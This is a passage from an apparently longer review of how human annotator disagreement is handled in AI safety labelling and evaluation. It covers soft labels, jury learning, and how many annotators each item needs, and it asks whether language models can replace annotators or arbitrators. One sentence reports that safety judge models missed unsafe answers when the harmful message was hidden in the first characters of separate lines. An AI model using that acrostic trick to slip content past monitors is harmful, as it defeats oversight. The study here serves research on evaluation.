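| Annotator 17 | Definitely broke the rule: "Some of these drugs are dangerous to cut back alone." |
| Annotator 52 | Probably didn't: "It tells him to inform his doctor." |
| Arbitrator 8, before reading the reasons | Probably didn't |
| Arbitrator 8, final rating | Probably broke the rule: "17 is right about the drugs, and the next visit could be months away." |
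| Background, given with consent | 17 is a pharmacist, 8 is a nurse, 52 preferred not to say |
| Final label | Broke the rule |

If the developer releases only the final label, this answer looks the same as one that everybody condemned. Nobody else can calculate how often the annotators agreed, or see that three annotators judging independently would have cleared the answer by two to one and that annotator 17's reason changed the result. If the developer later rewrites the rule to say how soon a patient must see a doctor, it can't search the annotators' reasons to find other answers that the change affects.

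Publishing the number of votes on each side helps, but it doesn't show who cast each vote. Suppose ten annotators split five to five on each of two answers. If the same five people objected both times, they may share a stricter standard, but if different people objected, the answers may be ambiguous. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs an anonymous ID for each annotator that stays the same from item to item.

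Xu and colleagues want developers to publish individual labels in this way. They cite an analysis that found developers of major models had virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. They also want datasets to separate disagreement from indifference. If a form forces a choice, two people who find the answers equally good can pick different ones and appear to disagree.

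### Training on shares of opinion

The simplest way to use the extra labels is to turn them into a soft label. If three of ten annotators call an answer harmful, its soft label is 0.3, whereas a majority vote would record 0. A classifier usually learns by adjusting its predicted probability *q* to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, where *s* is the label:

penalty = −[*s* log *q* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*)]

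When *s* is 0, the penalty keeps falling as *q* approaches 0, so the classifier learns to be certain. When *s* is 0.3, the penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.3, so the classifier learns to predict that about 30% of people would object. This could reduce the overconfidence that Muhumuza and colleagues found in a classifier trained on majority labels.

Soft labels preserve mistakes too. Xu and colleagues give an example in which 100 people judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence about technological advances in general. Eighty-two said it does, 17 said the first sentence leaves it open, and one said the two sentences contradict each other. The 17 have a sensible reading, since electronics might be an exception. The one vote for contradiction could easily be a mistake, but the soft label still gives contradiction a weight of 1%.

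A two-stage pipeline doesn't produce good soft labels by itself. With two annotators, the share who choose a given label can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Adding the arbitrator's final rating would mix an opinion formed after reading the annotators' reasons with two formed independently, and only disputed items would have a third rating. Even ten labels give only a rough estimate. If three of ten people object to an output, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole population who would object runs from about 7% to 65%.

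### Predicting each annotator

A model can also learn to predict each annotator's label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority labels can contradict each other. If most of one panel find a phrase hateful and most of another panel don't, two posts containing the phrase get opposite labels, and a model trained on the majority labels learns from that contradiction even though every annotator may have been consistent.

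They used 27,665 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 annotators. Their main model processes a post once and then has a separate output layer for each annotator, so it gives 18 predictions, which can then be put to a vote. They compared it with a model trained on majority labels and with 18 entirely separate models:

| Method | F1 score against the majority label (out of 100) | Training time |
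|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| A shared model with an output for each annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The separate models did worst, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model. The shared model learned from everyone's labels and took hardly any longer to train than the majority-trained model. But it wasn't reliably more accurate. On a second dataset, with 82 annotators, it beat the majority-trained model on only two of six emotions, and the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

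The model's predictions of disagreement may be more useful. The researchers multiplied the share of predicted votes on one side by the share on the other, which gives 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even split. The average was 0.049 (close to a vote of 17 to 1) when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 (close to 14 to 4) when it didn't. A developer could therefore send posts with divided predictions to a human moderator and let the model decide the rest.

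A model with one output per annotator becomes impractical when there are thousands of annotators, many of whom label only a few items. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead group annotators who tend to agree, then predict each group's label. They calculate kappa for every pair of annotators on the items both have labelled, then use a standard clustering method to sort the annotators into three or five groups. This needs no personal information, only the anonymous IDs.

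They tested their methods on 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, most of them in African languages. Only 15 had enough annotators to need grouping. On all 15, a shared model with one output per group scored higher than a model trained on majority labels, and on 11 it beat a shared model with one output per annotator.

Some of the gains over majority voting are misleading. On sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-trained model scored 26.5 and the grouped model 62.3. But 66% of the texts in that dataset are neutral, and a program that answered "neutral" every time would also score about 26.5. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and English hate speech, the majority-trained model also scored within half a point of what a constant answer would get. It probably failed to learn anything on these three datasets, so we can't use them to measure what majority voting loses.

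The researchers also scored every method by how well it matched the majority label. That shows whether individual labels help predict the majority, but not whether the model represents the minority well. A better test would compare the model's predictions for each group with labels from people who share its standard.

### Choosing whose votes count

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer decide who should judge. The developer sets out a jury by allocating seats to people with particular characteristics, and a model then does the following:

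1. It learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would judge a new item.
2. It draws annotators who fit the seats and predicts each one's judgement.
3. It averages the jury's predicted judgements and repeats the draw many times.
4. It reports the median of those averages, along with information about how the juries divided.

The way jury seats are divided between groups can decide the outcome. Suppose that 60% of the people a joke is about would call it harmful, compared with 20% of everyone else. On a jury of 12 with two seats for the targeted group, an average of 27% of jurors would call the joke harmful. With six seats the figure is 40%, and with nine it is 50%.

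Any labelling project chooses whose judgements count when it recruits annotators, often without saying so. Jury learning requires the developer to state that choice, so other people can challenge it. The developer can also change the jury without collecting new labels, for example by giving parents more seats when the product is aimed at children.

But the jurors' votes are a model's predictions. If the dataset has few labels from a group, the model may have learned little about how its members differ, and extra seats for that group would only repeat the same few people's views. The method also needs personal information, which according to Belay and colleagues includes race, political affiliation and religiosity. Their own method doesn't need this information, but the groups it finds have no names, so a developer can't use it to give priority to the people a harm affects.

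### Testing models on questions that divide people

If a test has only majority labels, a model gets no credit for giving the minority answer, even when the vote was three to two. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, scored models differently on questions where people disagreed. They asked five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts on a German state election. On two questions, including whether a post was political, Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.667, and they scored models against the majority label. On the other three, including whether a post was intolerant, they compared the model's probability with the share of annotators who said yes.

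One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probability for a label and the share of annotators who chose it. If three of five annotators call a post intolerant, a model that gives that label a probability of 60% gets a perfect score of 0. A model that gives it 100% gets (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, although both models match the majority.

The researchers tested three sizes of model from each of two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL. They conclude that larger models do best where people agree but often fall behind medium-sized ones where people disagree. The results support this only in part:

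| Model | Average F1, agreed questions (higher is better) | Brier score, "intolerant" (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, medium | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3, large | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, medium | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, large | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The large Qwen model lost its lead on intolerance but stayed ahead on the other two disputed questions, which each asked about a different way a post could be entertaining. The large Gemma model had no lead to begin with. These results come from only 300 posts and two model families that are now old, so they are a reason to check large models on divisive questions but don't establish a general rule about size.

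The scores on the entertainment questions suggest a bigger problem, which is that the models were poor at estimating how people would divide, whatever their size. Always answering 50% could never score worse than 0.25, because no share of annotators is more than 0.5 away from it, yet only one of the 12 scores on those questions was below 0.25. Ruiz and colleagues estimated each model's probability from only five runs, which often agreed. They suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them overconfident.

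### Ranking models more consistently

Disagreement also matters when a developer ranks several models, because a different set of annotators might put them in a different order. *STABLEVAL* is meant to make rankings more stable. It uses the same calculation as Dawid and Skene's model but keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing the most likely one. For an answer with an 11% chance of being harmful, as in the earlier example, Dawid and Skene's model would give the chatbot full credit, while *STABLEVAL* would give it 0.89. A chatbot's overall score is the average of these credits.

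The researchers repeatedly ranked the systems in four datasets using random subsets of the annotators. The table shows how much a system's rank typically varied, measured by the standard deviation, so lower is steadier:

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | *STABLEVAL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
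| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

*STABLEVAL* was steadier than majority voting on MT-Bench, less steady on another dataset, and tied with it on two others. The ties are weak evidence because each of those datasets had only two systems with clearly different scores. On MT-Bench, both methods produced the same ranking when all annotators were included.

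The paper reports that its method also consistently gave more accurate scores than majority voting in simulations, but its results include exceptions. With three labels per item, a common number in practice, the method's average squared error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0048 for majority voting. The method did much better than majority voting when many annotators were deliberately misleading. Dawid and Skene's model had the lowest error in every simulation.

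*STABLEVAL* still assumes that every item has one true label, so it shares the Dawid and Skene model's problem with annotators who hold a different standard. *STABLEVAL* warns that such models could obscure genuine minority perspectives if misused. For contested harms, a ranking might be steady only because the method consistently discounts the same people.

### How many annotators does each item need?

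In *Forest vs Tree*, Google researchers Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and annotators. They simulated comparisons between two models that label items. For each item, model A's answers have the same distribution as people's answers. Model B's answers have that distribution mixed with random noise, so B is always worse. The researchers asked how much data a statistical test needs to detect that B is worse.

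Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the best way to divide labels between items and annotators per item depends on the measure. More items help most when a test compares models with the majority label, but a test that compares them with the whole spread of opinion needs more annotators per item. For each of the five sets of labels they studied, 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten annotators per item.

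These simulations treated each item's annotators as unrelated to the next item's. In practice, the same people label many items, so one strict annotator affects every item they label. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) followed annotators across items. They compared models by how much each model's spread of answers differed from people's. On DICES, the best number of annotators per conversation rose from 40 to 100. On a dataset of toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of labels needed doubled from 500 to 1,000.

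The largest number the researchers tried was a hundred, so the best number for DICES could be higher. These figures are also for a large difference between the models, with 30% of model B's answers changed at random. Two versions of the same chatbot may differ by much less. When the researchers changed only 20%, DICES needed 2,500 labels instead of 1,000, and even 50,000 weren't enough if they scored the models against the majority label.

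Older studies seem to conflict. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that collecting up to 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. That study only compared one rating per document with two, and a second rating reveals little about how much opinions vary. Its result fits Korn and Welty's advice if the aim is an overall ranking.

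A project can use a pilot to choose its own number. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, had people rate 30 drawings first and measured the correlation ρ between two people's ratings of the same drawing. To give the average rating a reliability of at least 0.75, the number of annotators has to be at least:

*k* = 3(1 − ρ) / ρ

If ρ is 0.39, as in an earlier collection of drawings, five people are enough. *PainterBench* used 12 people because a pilot of 30 drawings gives an uncertain estimate of ρ, and the project planned for the low end of the plausible range. The formula applies to averages, so it doesn't show how many people are needed to represent a minority.

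Two annotators per dialogue may be enough for a project like STAR to estimate how often a model breaks the rules overall, but not how people divide over a particular dialogue.

### Is preserving disagreement an end in itself?

The methods so far keep disagreement because it is useful. Xu and colleagues go further and call human label variation a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

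1. People judge answers differently partly because they hold different values.
2. Developers use these judgements to train models that influence what many people decide and believe.
3. Merging the judgements teaches the models a consensus that doesn't exist.
4. Developers should therefore preserve the variation for its own sake, and not only when it improves performance.

The first three steps give good reasons to preserve disagreement, but those reasons are about consequences. The fourth step also requires a moral premise, such as that a developer who asks people for their judgement owes them some record of it. Xu and colleagues say that the variation embodies human pluralism, but they don't explain in detail why this gives the labels intrinsic value.

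They accept that some situations need a single decision, and take courts as a model. When judges can't agree, the majority's ruling binds everyone, but the court also publishes the dissenting opinions, so the losing arguments stay available for accountability and for later cases.

Arbitration is much like a court ruling, and courts keep dissenting opinions partly because later judges may adopt them. An annotator's overruled reasoning can have the same influence only if somebody reads it. A labelling project would therefore have to review overruled opinions when it revises its rules and let arbitrators look up earlier disputes.

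Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, worry that a project might mistake carelessness for a point of view. They recommend first removing avoidable errors through practice rounds, short tasks and clear instructions. Whether to keep the remaining disagreement depends on the task. The project should resolve it if annotators are counting words, but keep it if they have to draw on their own beliefs, as when identifying sexist language. Many tasks fall in between. Kraus and Kroll use "arbitrating" to mean deciding whether to resolve or keep disagreement, not having a third person rule on it.

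Like Aroyo and Welty, they warn against using detailed rules to force agreement. They describe researchers who classified television violence so strictly that a programme of funny home videos ended up in the same category as a crime series. The annotators agreed on classifications that few viewers would have accepted.

The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to. Xu and colleagues also want better training and clearer guidelines to reduce mistakes, and Kraus and Kroll also want to keep differences of judgement. They disagree about why those differences matter and whose judgement to collect. Kraus and Kroll want to know where expensive methods give the best return, and they sample a product's users. Xu and colleagues want annotators who reflect the diversity of the target population, even at extra cost.

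Removing errors first makes sense when they are obvious, but it is often unclear which labels are errors. The safest course is to correct a label by adding a new entry to the record and keeping the old one, so that someone can undo the correction if it turns out to have suppressed a reasonable view.

Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows that carefully collecting a range of opinions doesn't settle what to do. A company had to choose between two filters for questions to a chatbot. Out of 7,795 questions, the stricter filter blocked 988 that the other allowed, and the other blocked 23 that the stricter one allowed. The researchers took 50 of the 988 and asked 80 people, chosen to resemble the product's users, whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.21), but most answers leaned towards yes, so the researchers recommended the stricter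 filter.

The survey didn't cover whether the chatbot should refuse such questions. A user might agree that a question about religion calls for a subjective answer and still want the chatbot to discuss it. All the participants had university degrees and lived in one of six mainly English-speaking countries. They may resemble the product's users, but the sample leaves out other people its answers might affect.

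### Money and privacy

STAR's annotation took 1,622 hours, mostly for two readings of each dialogue. Ten readings of each would take about 8,100 hours. Keeping the two-stage pipeline and collecting eight more labels on a random sample of 500 dialogues would add only about 390 hours, or 24%, and would show how often two annotators miss a substantial minority view. The sample should include dialogues on which the annotators agreed, as should an audit by the arbitrator.

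Keeping individual annotators' labels also creates privacy risks that are hard to quantify. STAR had only about six non-binary participants, so a record that listed gender, race and age could identify one of them to a colleague. Even without names, an ID that links hundreds of labels can reveal what someone thinks about religion or politics, and a rationale may describe an experience that friends would recognise. But without a lasting ID, researchers can't model individual annotators or use the methods of Pandita and colleagues.

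A developer can reduce the risk by asking for consent to each use separately, publishing broad categories instead of exact ones, and withholding combinations that only a few people share. It could publish the labels and give only approved researchers access to the rationales and backgrounds. These measures also limit research, because the smallest groups are the hardest to protect and are often the ones whose views are lost in a majority vote.

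### Setting a threshold

A chatbot can't 30% release an answer. The earlier comparison between wrongly releasing an answer and wrongly blocking one can be turned into a general rule. If a wrong release is *h* times as bad, and everyone's judgement counts equally, the developer should block when the share of people who object is above:

threshold = 1 / (1 + *h*)

If a wrong release is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. If it is nine times as bad, perhaps because the users are children, the threshold is 10%. A majority vote sets the threshold at 50%, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

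If a developer keeps the individual labels, it can use different thresholds for different products, or change one later without paying for new labels. It can also use two thresholds, releasing answers that few annotators object to, blocking those that many object to, and sending the rest to a person. If three of ten annotators object to an answer, a 20% threshold would block it. But the share of all potential annotators who would object could easily be below 20%, so if the decision matters, the developer should collect more labels first.

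## Can language models take the place of the annotators or the arbitrator?

Collecting ten human labels for every answer is expensive, and language models cost far less. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of three model annotations and a model's ruling at about 2 to 4 cents per sentence, compared with about 55 cents for one pass by a crowd worker.

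Models can label while a person arbitrates, people can label while a model arbitrates, or models can do both while people check a sample.

### Models label and a person arbitrates

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, September 2026) studied whether software can check what peer reviewers say about scientific papers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately labelled 800 claims from reviews of papers submitted to two conferences in 2024. They labelled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. When the two labels differed, a person saw the claim, the source material and both labels, which were shown in random order without the models' names. The person could choose either label or give a new one.

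The researchers did this twice, first giving the models the authors' replies to the reviewers and then the paper itself:

| | Using the authors' replies | Using the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models agreed | 480 of 800 (60.0%) | 459 of 800 (57.4%) |
| Person upheld GPT-5-mini | 49.4% of splits | 49.3% of splits |
| Person upheld Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| Person rejected both | 8.1% | 10.3% |

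The human arbitrator did work that neither model could have done alone. When the two models disagreed, always following GPT-5-mini would have given the wrong label half the time, and a tie-breaker limited to the two proposed labels could not have given the right one in about one in ten cases.

Nobody arbitrated the claims on which the models agreed. As a check, two people labelled 300 claims, and the project's labels matched theirs on 90.3%. That figure appears to describe the labels after human arbitration, so it overstates what the models can do alone. When the models used the authors' replies, GPT-5-mini's own labels matched the final ones on 80% of claims and Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 77%, even though any label the models agreed on was counted as correct without review.

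The check puts a rough limit on mistakes that both models made. If the models agreed on about 60% of the 300 claims, as they did overall, at most 29 of those roughly 180 labels were wrong, or 16%. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues present the check as support for both sets of labels, but the two final sets agree on only 175 of the 800 claims, so the hand labels can't closely match both. The mix of labels in the check suggests that it covers the set based on the authors' replies.

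### Do a model's reasons sway the reviewer?

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, May 2026) re-examined two datasets of news summaries that people had already labelled for hallucinations, meaning statements that the article doesn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a reason for each judgement and quoted the first unsupported words they found. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the two models and the original label didn't all agree. These reviewers saw the models' labels and reasons, while the arbitrator in *Peerify* saw the models' labels but not their reasons.

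In each of these cases, at least one of the three had flagged a hallucination. Converting the published percentages to counts gives the following:

| Who had flagged a hallucination | Cases | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 44 | 43 |
| One model and the original label | 23 | 22 |
| One model only | 34 | 29 |
| The original label only | 40 | 13 |

The reviewers accepted 94 of the 101 hallucinations that at least one model had flagged (93%), but only 13 of the 40 that rested on the original label alone (33%). The models may have found real errors that the first annotators missed, since a reviewer can check a quoted phrase against the article. But the reviewers may have favoured whichever side gave reasons. The original labels came with none, and in those 40 cases both models had generated explanations of why the summary was fine.

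The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody reviewed the same summaries without the models' reasons. Atasoy and colleagues accept that the reasons and quotations can influence decisions. Their tie-breaking rule also favoured the models. If the two reviewers couldn't agree, the final label was the majority vote among the original label, the two models' labels and the two reviewers' labels. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their label became the final one.

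In the smaller dataset, the share of summaries on which both models matched the labels rose from 82.6% to 88.9% after the review. As in discrepant analysis, this share couldn't have fallen, because the researchers reviewed only disputed cases.

### Can a model arbitrate?

There is little direct evidence on models that arbitrate between people. *Guarding with Judgment* comes close, but its model only proposes a ruling and people choose. In a study first published in January 2026, Negi and colleagues tested models as adjudicators, but the first annotators were also models.

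Three models extracted opinions from reviews of laptops and restaurants. In the simpler task, each label had three parts: the thing under review, the words expressing the opinion, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. The harder task added a category, such as battery quality. The annotator that had done best on practice examples then read the review and all three sets of labels, and wrote the final set. In the group with the largest models, this was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and it produced its labels as follows:

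| Final label | Simpler task | Correct | Harder task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an annotator | 95.8% | 62% | 53.1% | 40% |
| Recombined from several annotators' labels | 0.6% | 12% | 13.6% | 17% |
| Contained something no annotator had proposed | 3.6% | 9% | 33.3% | 12% |

In the harder task, the adjudicator created 711 labels, of which only 84 matched the human reference. Some of these matches could not have come from a vote. For example, none of the three annotators chose the right category for a review that called a computer "great", but the adjudicator did.

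Although the adjudicator invented many wrong labels, it did better on the harder task than the best single annotator and all three voting rules. On the restaurant data, its F1 score was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for the best annotator and 0.27 for the best voting rule. On the simpler task, voting did better than the adjudicator on two of the four datasets. A project that uses a model as the adjudicator could send the labels the model invents to a person, since they are easy to identify and usually wrong.

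These shares don't carry over to a yes-or-no safety label, which has no parts to recombine. But a model could still invent a reason that neither annotator gave, and a later reader might mistake it for part of the original dispute.

The adjudicator also judged its own labels, which Negi and colleagues acknowledge could bias it. A larger adjudicator was not always better. In the simpler task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced worse final labels as an adjudicator than it had as an annotator. A 4-billion-parameter version designed to reason step by step did better with the same inputs. Developers therefore have to test a model as an arbitrator even if it is known to be a good annotator.

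### Models do both jobs and people audit

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, published in September, used models for both stages. They had 37,660 chatbot answers to risky questions in Chinese, far too many for experts to read. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 labelled each answer safe, unsafe or disputed. What happened next depended on how far they agreed:

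| First three labels | Who sets the provisional label | Share that experts check |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | The three models | 20% |
| Two against one | Opus 4.8 | 40% |
| All different | Opus 4.8 | 80% |

Three safety experts labelled the sampled answers without seeing the models' labels or each other's, then discussed any differences. Their decision replaced the models' label.

Unlike *STAR* and *Peerify*, this design includes a routine check of cases where the first annotators agreed. But the experts correct only the labels they read. If they found 5% of the unanimous labels in their sample were wrong, about 4% of all unanimous labels would still be wrong afterwards. A project using this design should therefore publish how often the experts overruled the models in each row of the table.

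### Do models disagree where people do?

If models disagree with each other on the same items as people do, a developer could use cheap model labels to find the answers that need human attention. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* on 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes. The three researchers labelled 100 texts per task themselves and gave the same texts and written rules to 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026.

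To measure how divided the models were on a text, they used 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answered yes. The score is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split:

| | People unanimous | People split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts that divided people as on texts that people agreed on. Unclear rules sometimes caused the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task, Krippendorff's alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed more with people. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer rules.

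However, the models disagreed less than people did on hard tasks. The published averages imply that, in the seven tasks with higher agreement, two randomly chosen models disagreed on roughly 12% of texts and two people on 13%. In the other seven tasks, the models disagreed on roughly 15% and the people on 25%. Disagreement between models is useful for finding texts that people disagree about, but a project that relied on it alone would miss some of them.

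Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first code a small random sample to test the rules. The project should then drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, and use disagreements among the remaining models to find more cases for human review. For items that stay ambiguous, they suggest reporting a range. If models and people clearly label 150 of 1,000 answers harmful and another 100 are ambiguous, the harmful share is between 15% and 25%.

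Disagreement between models can also mean that one of them missed something. In *Peerify*, the two models disagreed on 41% of factual claims and 38% of matters of opinion, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that factual claims are hard to check because the evidence may be one detail in a long paper.

A model can also disagree with people about items that are not ambiguous. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people compare each model-written line of dialogue with a professional writer's line. They then checked how often a model judge, a language model that scores other models' outputs, gave the score the five people chose most often. On a five-point scale, the judge matched that score 34% of the time when only two people had chosen it, 38% when three or four had,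 and 63% when all five had.

Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a score that only two of five people chose is an unreliable target. But the judge also failed to match 37% of the scores on which all five people agreed, and human disagreement can't explain those misses.

### Can models predict how people will divide?

Finding an item that annotators will disagree on is easier than predicting a split of, say, three to two. Ruiz and colleagues found that models were poor at estimating what share of annotators would choose a given label.

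*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (October 2026) seems at first to give a better result. It tested a system in which three model annotators gave labels and reasons, and a fourth model compared them and chose the final label. The models were DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus for text and Qwen3-235B-A22B-VL for images. The researchers added the system to the five human annotators as a sixth and recalculated kappa. Average kappa across the six tasks that had one was 0.61 for people alone and 0.59 with the system included.

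That second figure still mostly measures agreement between people, because 10 of the 15 pairs on a six-member panel are both human. If the panel's kappa is roughly the average over its pairs, the system's agreement with people was about 0.57. With a single model given a plain instruction as the sixth member, the panel's kappa was 0.54, which implies that the model's agreement with people was only about 0.41. The system also gives one label per item, so a high kappa wouldn't show that it can predict a split among annotators.

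Contested harms are a harder case than any of these. The three coders in the study by Nakamura and colleagues were doctoral students at the same university answering yes-or-no questions about political texts. We can't learn much from their disagreements about how Black and White annotators, or two psychiatrists with different philosophies, would divide over a chatbot's answer. A developer can ask a model to answer as a member of some group, but the answer is still a prediction, and it can only be checked against labels from the group's members. If a community is consulted because its members have a right to decide, even a perfect prediction wouldn't replace asking them.

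### When models validate models

*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, March 2026), a paper on labelling in education, warns of two risks when models act as annotators and judges. One is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The other is circular validation, in which models' labels are used as evidence that models are right. The paper argues for both concerns without measuring either, but the studies above contain examples.

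Subasic and colleagues wanted to show that their dialogues usually have one natural continuation. They had GPT-4o write two continuations for each of 100 dialogues and then judge whether the two had similar content. It classified 93% of these pairs as similar, compared with 74% of pairs of its answers to open-ended questions. This shows that GPT-4o tends to repeat itself on these dialogues, but people might continue them in many other ways.

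The study by Nakamura and colleagues has a milder form of the problem. GPT-5.5 helped write the rules for the 14 tasks and was also one of the 13 models that applied them. The researchers checked the rules against the published papers and found similar results when they used three of the original, more detailed rulebooks.

Yang and colleagues scored seven automated safety judges against their final labels, most of which came from models without an expert's check. A judge therefore scores higher if it shares the labelling models' mistakes than if it avoids them.

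Using models from different developers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because different models' errors are correlated, as Gorbett and colleagues found. All seven judges Yang and colleagues tested caught fewer unsafe answers when the harmful message was hidden in the first characters of separate lines or passages. A majority vote of those judges would probably have missed many of the same answers.

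Auditing a random sample of agreed labels can break this circle, provided that people do it without seeing the models' labels or reasons.
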